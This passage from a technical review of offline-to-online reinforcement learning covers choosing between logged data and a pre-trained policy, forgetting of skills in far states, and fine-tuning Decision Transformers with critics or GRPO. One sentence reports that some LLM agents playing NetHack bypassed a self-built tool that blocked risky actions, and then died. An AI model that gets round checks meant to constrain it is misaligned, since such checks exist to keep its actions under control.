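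It made only 2 of 8 correct predictions where the two priors were comparable. The average difference in outcome was below 0.1 in six of those eight settings, so a wrong choice there usually makes little difference. The total number of correct predictions also depends on the threshold for calling the priors comparable. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 moved far more settings into the comparable group and lowered the total to 37.

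Even with the same log, whether to keep the data or the policy can depend on how the policy was pre-trained. On one kitchen dataset, the recorded episodes average 0.59. Cal-QL's policy scored 0.76, while ReBRAC's scored 0.13 and the behavior-cloned policy scored 0.22. Choosing therefore requires running the policy to measure its return. When Li and colleagues replaced the measured return with the pre-trained critic's estimates, the rule was right in only 32 settings and exactly wrong in 19.

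They also looked at why a weak policy needs the log. In a representative case with a weak policy and no log, the critic's error on the old data rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its estimates diverged. In a case with a strong policy, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates remained stable. A weak policy collects few successes, so its new data probably do little to keep the critic's estimates accurate for good behaviour.

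Many robotics teams save only successful demonstrations, which gives the log an average of 1.0 and makes any imperfect policy the weaker prior. Twelve of the 63 settings had such a log, but the best pre-trained policy among them scored only 0.66, so the results provide little evidence about the common case where a team has such a log and a policy that already succeeds nine times in ten.

### Keeping both

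An engineer who can't decide between the log and the policy might keep both. The cautious version samples half of each batch from the log and keeps the offline algorithm's penalty. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, this version had the smallest drops but also limited later gains. Where the policy was the stronger prior, its best return after 500,000 steps averaged 0.27 above the baseline, compared with 0.47 for the warm-up. Zhou and colleagues also found that, on three tasks, Cal-QL with its log and penalty learned more slowly than RLPD did from random weights.

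Most of the trouble seems to come from the penalty. Li and colleagues also ran half-and-half sampling from the pre-trained weights with no penalty, and its average gain over the baseline held up well in all three groups:

| Average gain over the baseline after 500,000 steps | Policy stronger | About equal | Log stronger | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, no log | 0.47 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.24 |
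| Log and pre-trained weights | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Log and random weights | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Log, pre-trained weights and penalty | 0.27 | 0.65 | −0.17 | 0.16 |

Results varied widely between the tasks in these averages. Still, keeping the logged data and the weights while dropping the penalty was never far behind the best option, so it is a sensible default for someone who doesn't know which prior is stronger.

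### Resetting the weights

Resetting to random weights discards everything the networks learned, and RLPD can be thought of as pre-training followed by a complete reset. The reason to try a reset is that a heavily trained network may adapt badly. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained offline for 250,000 to 2 million steps. The fraction of active units in the network kept falling after offline performance had levelled off. Policies with longer offline training also improved less online, and those with 1 or 2 million steps hardly improved. This is a correlation, and the longer training may have done other harm, but it is still a good reason to stop offline training once the score stops rising.

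Li and colleagues found only modest support for complete resets. Where the logged data was the stronger prior, the reset agent did better than the agent with pre-trained weights in 13 of 23 settings. Where the pre-trained policy was stronger, resetting hurt short-term performance. After 50,000 online steps, the reset agents' best return was still 0.03 below the baseline on average, while that of agents with a warm-up was 0.17 above it.

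Another option is to reset only the critic, as Dong and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pre-train only a policy, by cloning. Before the agent goes online, they add a new critic and train it on the log for about 0.5% of the total training steps. Across eight groups of simulated tasks, this mostly matched or beat reusing an offline critic. The clearest gain was on a button puzzle, where one algorithm reached a success rate of about 0.7 with the new critic, compared with less than 0.4 with the offline one. The two methods usually differed little on three simpler manipulation tasks.

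Resetting the policy is riskier than resetting the critic. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, WSRL did much worse on the kitchen tasks without the pre-trained policy. A reset should therefore start with the critic, and include the policy only if the policy hardly ever succeeds.

### When the log has to go

The warehouse company can't always choose to keep the logged data. It may have to delete its recordings for privacy reasons, or it may buy a trained policy from a supplier who never shares the data. Without the log, continued behavioural cloning soon erases what the agent learned in pre-training. Islam and colleagues studied how this happens and how to prevent it.

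Most of their agents use a flow policy, a network that gradually turns random noise into an action. Different noise gives different actions, so the policy can represent two good ways of gripping the same box. The more common Gaussian policy has a single peak. If operators sometimes grip from the left and sometimes from the right, it may put the peak in the middle, where neither grip works. In IFQL, one of the algorithms tested, the flow serves as a behavioural prior, a model of which actions are plausible. It generates 32 or 64 actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest critic estimate.

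The damage compounds because each round of training narrows the data for the next. Suppose the critic happens to score the left grip higher early on. The replay buffer fills with left grips, and cloning makes the flow propose them even more often. The critic then gets too few examples of right grips to learn that they work better on some boxes.

Islam and colleagues traced this loop in their runs. With cloning on, the flow's error on held-out logged actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps, and its proposals became less varied. In the block-arranging task, the robot's movements also became small and local. The critic gradually lost its ability to distinguish steps in the best fifth of the logged episodes from steps in the worst fifth. These changes alone don't prove that each caused the next, but turning cloning off prevented them.

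The remedy is to freeze the flow at the switch to online training and let only the critic, and any separate acting network, keep learning. Islam and colleagues tested this on 35 tasks in seven simulated domains, with three algorithms and three runs per task. Freezing improved average success for all three algorithms, and the results often came close to those of agents that still had the log. Stopping the cloning later helped less, as final success after a million online steps shows:

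| Cloning stops | Arranging two blocks | Four-legged robot dribbling a ball |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| After 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| After 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The small rise between 500,000 and 800,000 steps is probably noise, because each task had only three runs. In other experiments in the same paper, continued cloning left agents with no successes, a worse result than the bottom row.

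Milder remedies were not enough. Islam and colleagues varied the strength of the cloning term from a tenth to ten times its usual value, and performance collapsed at every setting. Clearing the optimiser's stored statistics made no difference. A warm-up of 25,000 steps, five times as long as WSRL's, kept performance from falling to zero, but the agents still ended well below those with a frozen flow.

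The frozen flow also has to influence what the agent does. In another algorithm, FQL, a faster second network chooses the actions, and training pulls it towards the frozen flow while raising the critic's estimates of its actions. Success on the block task was 0.98 with this pull and zero without it. This fits Cho and colleagues' earlier finding that keeping the policy near its pre-trained behaviour can prevent a collapse when changes to the critic do not.

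Freezing did not work with a Gaussian policy in IFQL, which made no progress when a Gaussian replaced the flow. ReBRAC, which has a Gaussian-type policy, collapsed with or without cloning. Islam and colleagues conclude that the prior must be able to represent several different good actions. The ReBRAC result is weaker evidence for this than the IFQL result, because ReBRAC has no separate frozen model, and turning off cloning lets its only policy drift. WSRL also normally uses a Gaussian policy, but it improves without the logged data. A Gaussian policy can evidently be a good starting point for further training even if it is a poor source of proposals when frozen.

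### What a frozen policy cannot do

With IFQL, the arm can only choose among actions that the frozen flow proposes. Agents pre-trained on noisy, low-quality logs improved online despite this limit, presumably because those logs contained useful actions among the bad ones. Islam and colleagues also tested two tasks with 300 human demonstrations each, from six operators of varying skill, and found that freezing the flow without keeping the log worked as well as keeping the log. All the demonstrations were successful, so the rule of the stronger prior would favour keeping the log unless the policy was almost perfect. A flow trained on a log may preserve enough of it to make the recordings less important. But if coiled hoses need a twist of the wrist that no operator made, the critic can't select it, and Islam and colleagues accept that a large change in the environment may require the prior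 to adapt.

Adding a small learned correction to the frozen policy's action gives the robot some of this freedom. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) does this on a real mobile robot that places objects and sweeps up litter. Training did not use the original demonstrations. It started from only 500 to 600 steps of successful episodes, which the frozen policy collected with a human taking over when necessary. The correction has a fixed maximum size, which leaves mistakes uncorrected if it is set too low and makes exploration harder and training unstable if it is set too high.

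Engineers now use the same approach with large robot models. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) trains a correction for a robot hand on top of a frozen vision-language-action model. Setting the correction to zero restores the original model's behavior exactly. The paper also describes methods that leave the large model frozen and either train small networks on its internal features or learn which noise to feed it.

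A frozen copy of the pre-trained policy can also be used to measure changes that success on the current task won't reveal. Zhou and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far WSRL's policy had moved from the pre-trained one. It had changed little in the states the agent visited online, but much more in the states recorded in the log, which in the mazes include many places irrelevant to the current goal. Zhou and colleagues regard this as useful specialisation, and it is harmless for an agent with only one goal, but it could be the beginning of forgetting for an arm that may have to handle boxes again next month.

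### A procedure for choosing

1. Run the pre-trained policy without any learning for at least 50 episodes and record its average return. Save the data, since they can also serve as the warm-up. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error from 50 episodes is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 15 points between policy and log may be chance.
2. Calculate the average return of the logged episodes with the same reward and time limit. Check whether someone removed the failures, because a log of successes will look stronger than almost any policy.
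3. If the policy is clearly stronger, start from it with a warm-up and an ordinary online algorithm. Keep the offline penalty only if the policy is already close to the best possible result, as Li and colleagues found that the penalty beat the warm-up only in such cases.
4. If the log is clearly stronger, take half of every batch from it. Start from random weights if the policy almost never succeeds and there is time for several hundred thousand steps. Otherwise keep the policy and consider a new critic.
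5. If the two are close, or a log of successes makes the comparison doubtful, use the log and the pre-trained weights together without the penalty.
6. If the log has to go, decide this before pre-training and train a flow or diffusion policy on it while it still exists. Stop cloning at the first online update and let a critic choose among the frozen policy's proposals. If the right action is missing from the proposals, add a limited correction.

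If a simulator or a second robot is available, short trials of two or three options are better than relying on the rule alone. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no single method is best in every environment. It proposes training several candidate policies and using part of the online budget to find out which will be best after fine-tuning, since the policy with the highest initial score may not be.

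## Skills lost because training stops visiting them

Suppose the warehouse fits lids to its bins. The arm already knows how to pick up a box and place it on the conveyor, but it has never opened a lid. At the start of online training, it fails to open the lid in nearly every attempt, so it rarely reaches a box. Almost all its new data shows closed bins, and the updates that teach it to open lids also change weights it uses for picking. By the time it can open a lid, it may have forgotten how to pick up and place the box.

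*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) described this mechanism and tested it in two video games and on simulated robot tasks. The paper divides a task into "close" states, which the agent meets soon after the start, and "far" states, which it can reach only through the close ones. Early fine-tuning covers little except the close states, so skill in the far states decays before the agent needs it. The agent forgets part of the task it is practising, so the problem affects even companies that don't need it to remember old tasks.

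Wołczyk and colleagues distinguish two cases. In a state coverage gap, pre-training covered only the far states, as with the arm and the lids. In an imperfect cloning gap, the pre-trained policy is a slightly flawed copy of a good one. It handles both parts of the task fairly well, but its small errors add up and it seldom reaches the far states. Training then corrects the early errors, but the later skills deteriorate. Any policy cloned from a log could have an imperfect cloning gap.

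### A two-room example

A delivery robot starts in a room where it has to drive right to reach the door. In the second room it has to drive left to its dock. A sensor gives the reading o = −c in the first room and o = +c in the second. The robot's entire policy consists of two numbers, w and b:

probability of driving right = σ(w × o + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability: σ(3) is about 0.95, and σ(−3) about 0.05. Suppose w and b start at zero. An engineer trains the robot in the second room until it drives left there 95% of the time, then only in the first room until it drives right there 95% of the time. Ordinary gradient steps give these results:

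| | Rooms look alike (c = 0.1) | Rooms look different (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| w and b after the second room | −0.3 and −3 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| w and b after the first room | −0.9 and 2.9 | −3 and 0 |
| Drives left in the second room, before | 95% | 95% |
| Drives left in the second room, after | 6% | 95% |

When the rooms look alike, training mostly changes b, which has the same effect in both rooms, so the robot loses its second-room skill even though it never received a bad reward there. The robot keeps both skills when the rooms look different, because w can encode the difference.

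The example simplifies a test by Wołczyk and colleagues in which an agent walks to an apple and back. They found more forgetting when the two phases looked more alike to the agent, and also when the apple was further away, since the agent then took longer to reach the second phase. The loss can be permanent, as in another of their toy problems, where training settled on a policy worth 2.22 although the best was worth 10.

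### Three ways to protect an unvisited skill

One remedy is to keep cloning the pre-trained policy on old data. The program stores states from pre-training and, at each online update, adds a penalty for changing the policy's behaviour in them. The penalty is the average KL divergence over the stored states:

KL = sum over actions of π₀(a|s) × log(π₀(a|s) / π(a|s))

Here π₀ is the pre-trained policy and π is the current one, and the penalty is zero when they agree. For the delivery robot, the stored states come from the second room, so the penalty keeps its behaviour steady there and leaves it free to change in the first. This differs from the harmful cloning that Islam and colleagues studied because the data comes from the states where behaviour needs to be protected rather than from the agent's recent experience.

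The second remedy, often called kickstarting, applies the same formula to the states the agent is visiting now. It needs a frozen copy of the pre-trained policy but no old data. In the two-room example with c = 0.1, it would do harm because the robot visits only the first room, where its pre-trained policy drives left 95% of the time, and the penalty would pull it towards this wrong action.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) restrains the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to attaching a spring to each weight:

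loss = loss on the new task + sum over weights of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ, the stiffness of the spring, comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities depend on each weight. To estimate it, the program runs the old network on old data, takes the derivative of the log-probability of an output with respect to the weight, squares it and averages. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a fairly stable estimate on an image-classification task.

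The formula can be justified with Bayes' rule. After the old task, some weight values are more plausible than others, and these plausibilities are the starting point for the new task. EWC approximates them with a bell curve centred on each old weight, and the curve is narrower when Fᵢ is larger.

In the two-room example with c = 0.1, F is 100 times as large for b as for w, because the policy multiplies w by a reading of only 0.1 and the Fisher information squares this factor. The penalty for learning the first room is therefore smallest when b moves from −3 to about 0 and w from −0.3 to about −30. The robot then still drives left in the second room 95% of the time. A penalty that weighted both parameters equally would not preserve this behaviour. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried equal weighting on a series of digit-recognition tasks, the network forgot less than it did without a penalty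 but could not learn the new task properly.

| Remedy | What it needs to store | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on old data | Old states, with the pre-trained policy's action probabilities | The old data is gone, or does not cover the skill |
| KL penalty on current states | A frozen copy of the policy | The old policy is wrong in the early states, or the agent takes long to reach the later ones |
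| EWC | The old weights and one importance value for each | The network is too small to learn with stiff weights, or small weight changes still add up to different behaviour |

EWC adds the least computation, because the other two process extra examples or run a second network at every update. All three can limit an agent's improvement if the pre-trained policy was poor. An off-policy agent can also replay old data, as RLPD does.

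### Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage robot task

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and rarely earns a reward. To create a state coverage gap, Wołczyk and colleagues pre-trained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then trained it on the whole game and kept testing it in Room 7. With plain fine-tuning, its success there dropped considerably and began to recover only when the agent reached the room again, after about 20 million steps. It never returned to the pre-trained level. With cloning or EWC, success in Room 7 stayed close to that level throughout. Cloning gave the better overall score of the two, but it did not prevent the early drop in a version where pre-training began at Room 14.

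The robot experiment gives better evidence about the cause. In each episode, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. It had already mastered the last two stages before fine-tuning. Under plain fine-tuning, its success on the final stage fell to zero within 100,000 steps, and overall it learned no faster than an agent that started from random weights. With cloning, it completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

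Wołczyk and colleagues then moved the two familiar stages to the beginning of the task. The forgetting disappeared, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the protected versions. This supports their explanation, since only the order had changed, not the skills or the network. Adding more unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones made forgetting worse. They scored how much pre-training helped with the peg, where 0 means no faster than a random start and 1 means perfect from the outset. With one new stage in front, plain fine-tuning scored 0.28 and cloning scored 0.92. With four, the scores were 0.03 and 0.94. Cloning preserved good performance with only 100 stored samples, although the initial drop was larger.

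### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game, so an agent has to learn general skills. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network that other researchers had cloned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written bot. It averaged 5,218 points but rarely left the first level, whereas the bot went deeper. They treated the first level as the close states and the rest as the far ones, and continued training with a version of PPO, a common on-policy algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. At the end they ran 1,000 games from the last checkpoint of each run:

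| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning on old data | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty on current states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the score to one eighth of its starting value. An untrained critic probably didn't cause the drop, because Wołczyk and colleagues had first trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. The starting score was then the record for a neural network playing this character, and adding the KL penalty roughly doubled it. The penalty suits this case because the clone already played the first level fairly well.

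The evidence that a remedy helps is stronger than the evidence for which remedy works best. The KL penalty weakened during training, but the cloning penalty stayed at full strength, which may have limited how much the cloning runs improved later. The runs with a remedy also omitted the usual bonus for random actions, which could explain part of their advantage over plain fine-tuning.

To test their agents in the far states, Wołczyk and colleagues ran AutoAscend until it reached level 4 or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in a side branch of the dungeon. They saved 200 games at each place and had their agents continue from there. Cloning and the KL penalty both helped consistently on level 4. On Sokoban, cloning preserved the skill better because its data included the puzzle from the first update, while the agent with the KL penalty seldom got that far early in training. Solving Sokoban unlocks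 valuable equipment but earns no immediate reward, so training on short-term reward does little to preserve the skill.

### Minecraft

An earlier Minecraft experiment gave similar evidence. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to imitate about 70,000 hours of online gameplay video, then trained it further on videos of the early game. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of play. This requires obtaining a long series of items in order, from logs and planks through a furnace and smelted iron to diamonds, and the agent received a reward for each. They worried that the agent would lose skills it had learned from the videos before it got far enough to use them.

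They therefore added a KL penalty towards the frozen pre-trained policy. A weak penalty failed to protect the skills and a permanently strong one kept the agent from pursuing the reward, so they started the coefficient at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% per iteration, halving it about every 1,400 iterations. The resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12%.

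Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after 100,000 of the 1.3 million episodes. It collected logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, but never got further. Baker and colleagues think it lost skills such as making a wooden pickaxe while it was learning to chop wood.

That is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the stalled agent the materials for a pickaxe. The penalty also replaced the bonus for random actions, so it guided exploration towards what human players do. An agent without the penalty might stall simply because it explores badly. Each condition had only one training run, and the unpenalised agent needed a much lower learning rate to learn anything. The later robot experiments, with at least 20 runs per condition and separate tests of each stage, are better evidence for forgetting.

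### Offline supervision for a vision-language-action model

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tried two of these remedies while training OpenVLA, a large open-source robot model, in simulation with LoRA and PPO. One version added a KL penalty towards a reference policy trained by imitation on 2,000 demonstrations. The other added a cloning loss on the demonstrations. In both, the extra term kept its full weight for 100,000 steps and then faded to zero by step 300,000.

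| Method | Online steps | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PPO, starting from the imitation policy | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| PPO with cloning loss | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Training with the KL penalty matched ordinary PPO's performance in half the online steps. Starting from the imitation policy without the penalty helped less, and did particularly badly when the unfamiliar scenes required different movements (0.51, versus 0.79 with the penalty).

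This result is mainly about faster learning. The penalised agents started from a model with less imitation training than the reference policy, and the penalty pulled them towards that better policy. Poyarkov and colleagues did not measure whether late-stage skills decayed, or combine the imitation start with the penalty, which would be the closest match to the NetHack experiment. The results also seem considerably noisy. With the penalty at a sixth of its best strength, success was 0.68 in familiar scenes and 0.52 in unfamiliar ones, worse than with no penalty. Each setting had only one or two training runs, on a single benchmark.

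### What has changed since

In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) have since set a new record on the NetHack score task by training agents online for 30 billion steps, without starting from a cloned policy. Their agents learned separate behaviours for gaining points and recovering health, and a controller that switches between them. Pre-training is evidently not essential with so much experience, but few robots could collect that much.

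Language-model agents have since gone much further. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026, on its third attempt. A month later, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) described four agents that defeated the game's final dragon in just over 27 hours. These agents write programs and keep notes, which further training cannot overwrite as it does weights. But they can still fail to use what they have stored. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote itself a tool that blocks risky prayers in NetHack, but some later agents bypassed it and died when they prayed.

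Agents that change their weights can still lose skills that training no longer covers. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that a vision-language-action model's success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6% after it was trained by imitation on new ones. Rehearsing demonstrations the model had produced itself reduced the drop.

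But this forgetting is less widespread than the 2024 results suggested. Wołczyk and colleagues did not test LoRA or models with more than a billion weights. Hu, Shim and colleagues later found little forgetting when they combined a large pre-trained model, LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning. When they removed any one of the three, the model quickly lost its pre-trained abilities. Zhou and colleagues found an exception among smaller networks too. After a warm-up, WSRL's critic stayed close to its pre-trained estimates in logged states, even though it no longer trained on the old data. Engineers therefore need to measure forgetting in each agent.

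### Testing from deep in the task

Tests that start at the beginning of the task cannot reveal this kind of forgetting. The arm with the lidded bin scores zero on its first day because it can't open lids, and it still scores zero a week later, when it has also forgotten how to pick up boxes. To detect that loss, the engineer needs to start some tests with the lid already open.

In a simulator, the engineer can save states from successful episodes at each stage and load them for tests. If the agent cannot reach a stage, an expert program or a human can play up to that point, as AutoAscend did in NetHack. With a real robot, someone can arrange the objects by hand. The engineer should record success from each stage before the first update and repeat the same tests during training, often at first, because the simulated arm lost a stage within 100,000 steps. If success from the late stages falls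 while the agent is still struggling with the early ones, cloning on data from the late stages is the natural remedy. If the agent handles the early stages reasonably well, a KL penalty on current states is also worth trying.

Another way to check for forgetting, without running new episodes, is to store some of the pre-trained policy's successful actions and measure the probability the current policy assigns to them. However, these probabilities can stay high after a skill is lost. The simulated arm's policy still assigned high probability to some of the correct actions after its success on the final stage had fallen to zero.

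## Fine-tuning Decision Transformers online

A Decision Transformer has no critic, so it avoids the pessimistic value estimates that make many other agents worse at the start of online training. But without a critic, it also has no way to compare actions, which makes it hard to improve through online experience.

### Requesting a return

At every step, a Decision Transformer's input includes the return-to-go, the reward still to come. Suppose the warehouse arm earns 1 for each part it places, and in a four-step episode it places parts at the second and fourth steps. The returns-to-go are then 2, 2, 1 and 1. The network reads the most recent K steps, often 20, and predicts each action from what came before it. For continuous movements, the loss is the squared error:

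loss = average over the K steps of (recorded action − predicted action)²

Decision Transformers are trained by behavioural cloning with the return as an extra input. When one controls a robot arm, the operator specifies a target return, but no part of the network checks whether the predicted actions will achieve it.

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, show how a high request can fail in a task with one state and one step. The agent picks a number a between −1 and 1, which one can picture as the strength of a grip. The reward is (a + 1)² up to a = 0 and 1 − 2a above it, so the best choice is 0. The log contains only very weak and very strong grips:

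| Grip strength a | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| In the log? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Now the operator requests a return of 1. No recorded episode earned close to that, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates. In the log, strong grips earned about −0.8 and weak ones about 0, so the obvious pattern is that weaker grips earn more. A network that extends this pattern will choose −1, the weakest grip possible, and earn 0.

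Yan and colleagues also use a general bound, from a 2022 paper by Brandfonbrener and co-workers:

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the episode length, ε is a constant, and α is the lowest probability, across starting states, that the policy that generated the log earns exactly the requested return. For requests above the best return in the log, α becomes small, and under the paper's assumptions 1/α grows at least as fast as the requested return to the power of 1.5. Yan and colleagues conclude that the achieved return must fall as the requested return rises. This conclusion seems too strong, because a looser limit on the shortfall allows a bigger shortfall but doesn't force one.

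Experimental results are often better than the example suggests. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) found that a simulated one-legged hopping robot's achieved return rose with the requested return and then levelled off, even when the requested return was far outside the range in the log.

### How Online Decision Transformer learns

The original Decision Transformer always gives the same action for the same input, so it doesn't explore. Online Decision Transformer instead outputs a mean and a variance for each action, and training raises the log-probability of the recorded actions. It also keeps the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, above a minimum β:

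loss = −(log-probability of the recorded actions) − λ × entropy

The weight λ rises when the entropy is below the minimum β and falls when it is above. The minimum applies to the average over K steps, so the arm can vary its approach to a box and still be precise when it closes the gripper.

After pre-training, the online stage works as follows:

1. Fill the replay buffer with the highest-return episodes from the log.
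2. Run one whole episode with randomly sampled actions, requesting twice the return of an expert.
3. Add this episode to the buffer and remove the oldest one.
4. Replace the requested returns-to-go with the ones the agent actually achieved.
5. Make 300 updates on random stretches of the stored episodes, then go back to step 2.

Step 4 is called hindsight return relabelling. Suppose the operator requests a return of 4 and the arm places only one part, which earns 1. Relabelling changes the 4 to 1 in the training data, so the network doesn't learn that these actions earn 4. When Zheng and colleagues turned relabelling off, the hopping robot soon stopped improving. A version without random actions also did worse, and its performance began to decline after about 600,000 online steps.

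"Online Decision Transformer" compares its method, ODT, with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method with a critic, on eight logs of simulated robots walking, running or hopping. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. After 200,000 online steps, ODT had gained 49.7 points in total over the eight logs, and IQL had gained 5.6. But IQL had started higher, and the final averages were nearly equal, at 75.6 for ODT and 74.7 for IQL. One log of the hopping robot accounted for 31 of ODT's 49.7 points.

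### Why the loss does not push towards better actions

In the grip example, suppose the operator keeps requesting a return of 1 and the arm tries strengths of −0.9 and −0.8, which earn 0.01 and 0.04. Relabelling stores each attempt under the return it earned. The updates then make the network better at producing −0.8 when the requested return is 0.04, but the operator is still requesting 1, and the buffer has no example of how to earn it.

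A critic could learn from the same two attempts that the reward rises as the grip gets stronger, and the policy would then move from −0.8 towards −0.7 and on towards 0. Improving the policy this way requires the derivative of the return with respect to the action, while a Decision Transformer learns how the action changes with the return. When Yan and colleagues ran the example, Online Decision Transformer never found the best grip, but a simple critic-based algorithm found it quickly.

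Online Decision Transformer can still improve indirectly. If random variation produces an unusually good episode, the buffer stores it with its true, higher return, and the network can copy it the next time it is conditioned on a high return. This is more likely when the log already contains decent behaviour, as the logs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison did.

Yan and colleagues' remedy is to train a critic as well and add its estimate to the loss:

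loss = (recorded action − predicted action)² − 0.1 × Q(state, predicted action)

TD3, an off-policy algorithm that keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate in its training targets, trains the critic. Adding it to Online Decision Transformer raised the average final score on twelve locomotion logs from 55.1 to 88.4. The gain was largest on the four logs of random behaviour, where the average rose from 17.6 to 66.3. On one log of moderately good hopping, the original method scored higher, at 97.8 against 89.1.

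The critic accounted for most of the performance on these tasks, since dropping the supervised loss online lowered the average only to 87.6. With a simulated robot hand, however, training on the critic alone often failed, and combining it with the supervised loss worked better. Yan and colleagues think the agent struggled to recover from bad policies reached during exploration. The supervised loss may help by keeping the policy close to past behaviour.

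### Training with reinforcement learning alone

Yan and colleagues also tried PPO, the on-policy algorithm from the NetHack experiments, and it worked badly. Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, trace the failure to relabelling. PPO learns from episodes that a slightly older version of the policy collected, and it corrects for the difference with a ratio:

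ratio = new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of the action

In a Decision Transformer, both probabilities in the ratio depend on the requested return. Suppose the arm chose a side grip with probability 0.5 when the requested return was 4, and an update has since raised that probability to 0.55. The correct ratio is 1.1. But the arm earned a return of only 1, so after relabelling, the program computes both probabilities for a request of 1. If these are 0.05 before the update and 0.15 after it, the ratio is 3, even though the update barely changed the probability of the side grip under the original request.

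In Luo and Zhu's tests, relabelling made the ratios highly unstable. The hopping robot's performance improved for a while and then collapsed, and a robot hand never learned to open a door. Both learned much better without relabelling. Relabelling helps the supervised loss, which requires a true description of what happened, but it harms the loss that uses the ratios, because computing a ratio requires the exact input that the policy had when it acted.

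Their main method adapts GRPO, an algorithm from language-model training that needs no critic. GRPO makes several attempts at the same problem and compares each with the group's average:

advantage = (return of this attempt − group average) / group standard deviation

Updates make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For language models, one score covers a whole answer. In robot control, one score for a whole episode gives little information about which movements helped, and a four-legged robot trained this way failed to learn.

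Luo and Zhu therefore return the simulator to a state from the middle of an episode and run eight short branches from it, each 3 to 15 steps long. Each branch then continues for 30 to 400 more steps without random variation, so they can measure how well it turns out. The update uses only the short branch, with one ratio for the whole branch instead of one per action. They start the branches where the policy is most uncertain, which speeds up learning.

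They also ran PPO without relabelling, using a second network to estimate state values. Average final scores over three runs were:

| Method | Random locomotion logs (3) | Better locomotion logs (6) | Robot hand (6) | Small maze (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before online training | 12.7 | 59.9 | 13.6 | 57.5 |
| IQL | 40.8 | 102.2 | 25.2 | 45.6 |
| Online Decision Transformer | 20.1 | 85.1 | 8.1 | 76.5 |
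| Online Decision Transformer with TD3 | 82.3 | 111.2 | 97.9 | 99.5 |
| PPO without relabelling | 107.7 | 116.7 | 65.2 | 23.5 |
| GRPO with branches | 106.7 | 129.6 | 109.2 | 96.9 |

Online Decision Transformer ended below its starting point on the robot-hand tasks. PPO was erratic, scoring above 129 on both hammering logs but close to zero on one of the two door logs. In one maze, its success rate fell from 50% to zero.

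The gains from GRPO require much more interaction with the environment. Luo and Zhu state that their methods use several to tens of times as many interactions as the alternatives, and they compare final performance after long training. However, each round of training takes far fewer network updates. This makes the methods better suited to a fast simulator than to a real robot arm, where attempts are harder to collect.

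A real robot arm also can't go back to the exact moment before a hose slipped and try eight different movements. When such resets are impossible, Luo and Zhu train a critic with TD3 and use it to score eight candidate actions. This variant still performed well in a test on one locomotion log, but it reintroduces a critic.

### Compared with critic-based agents

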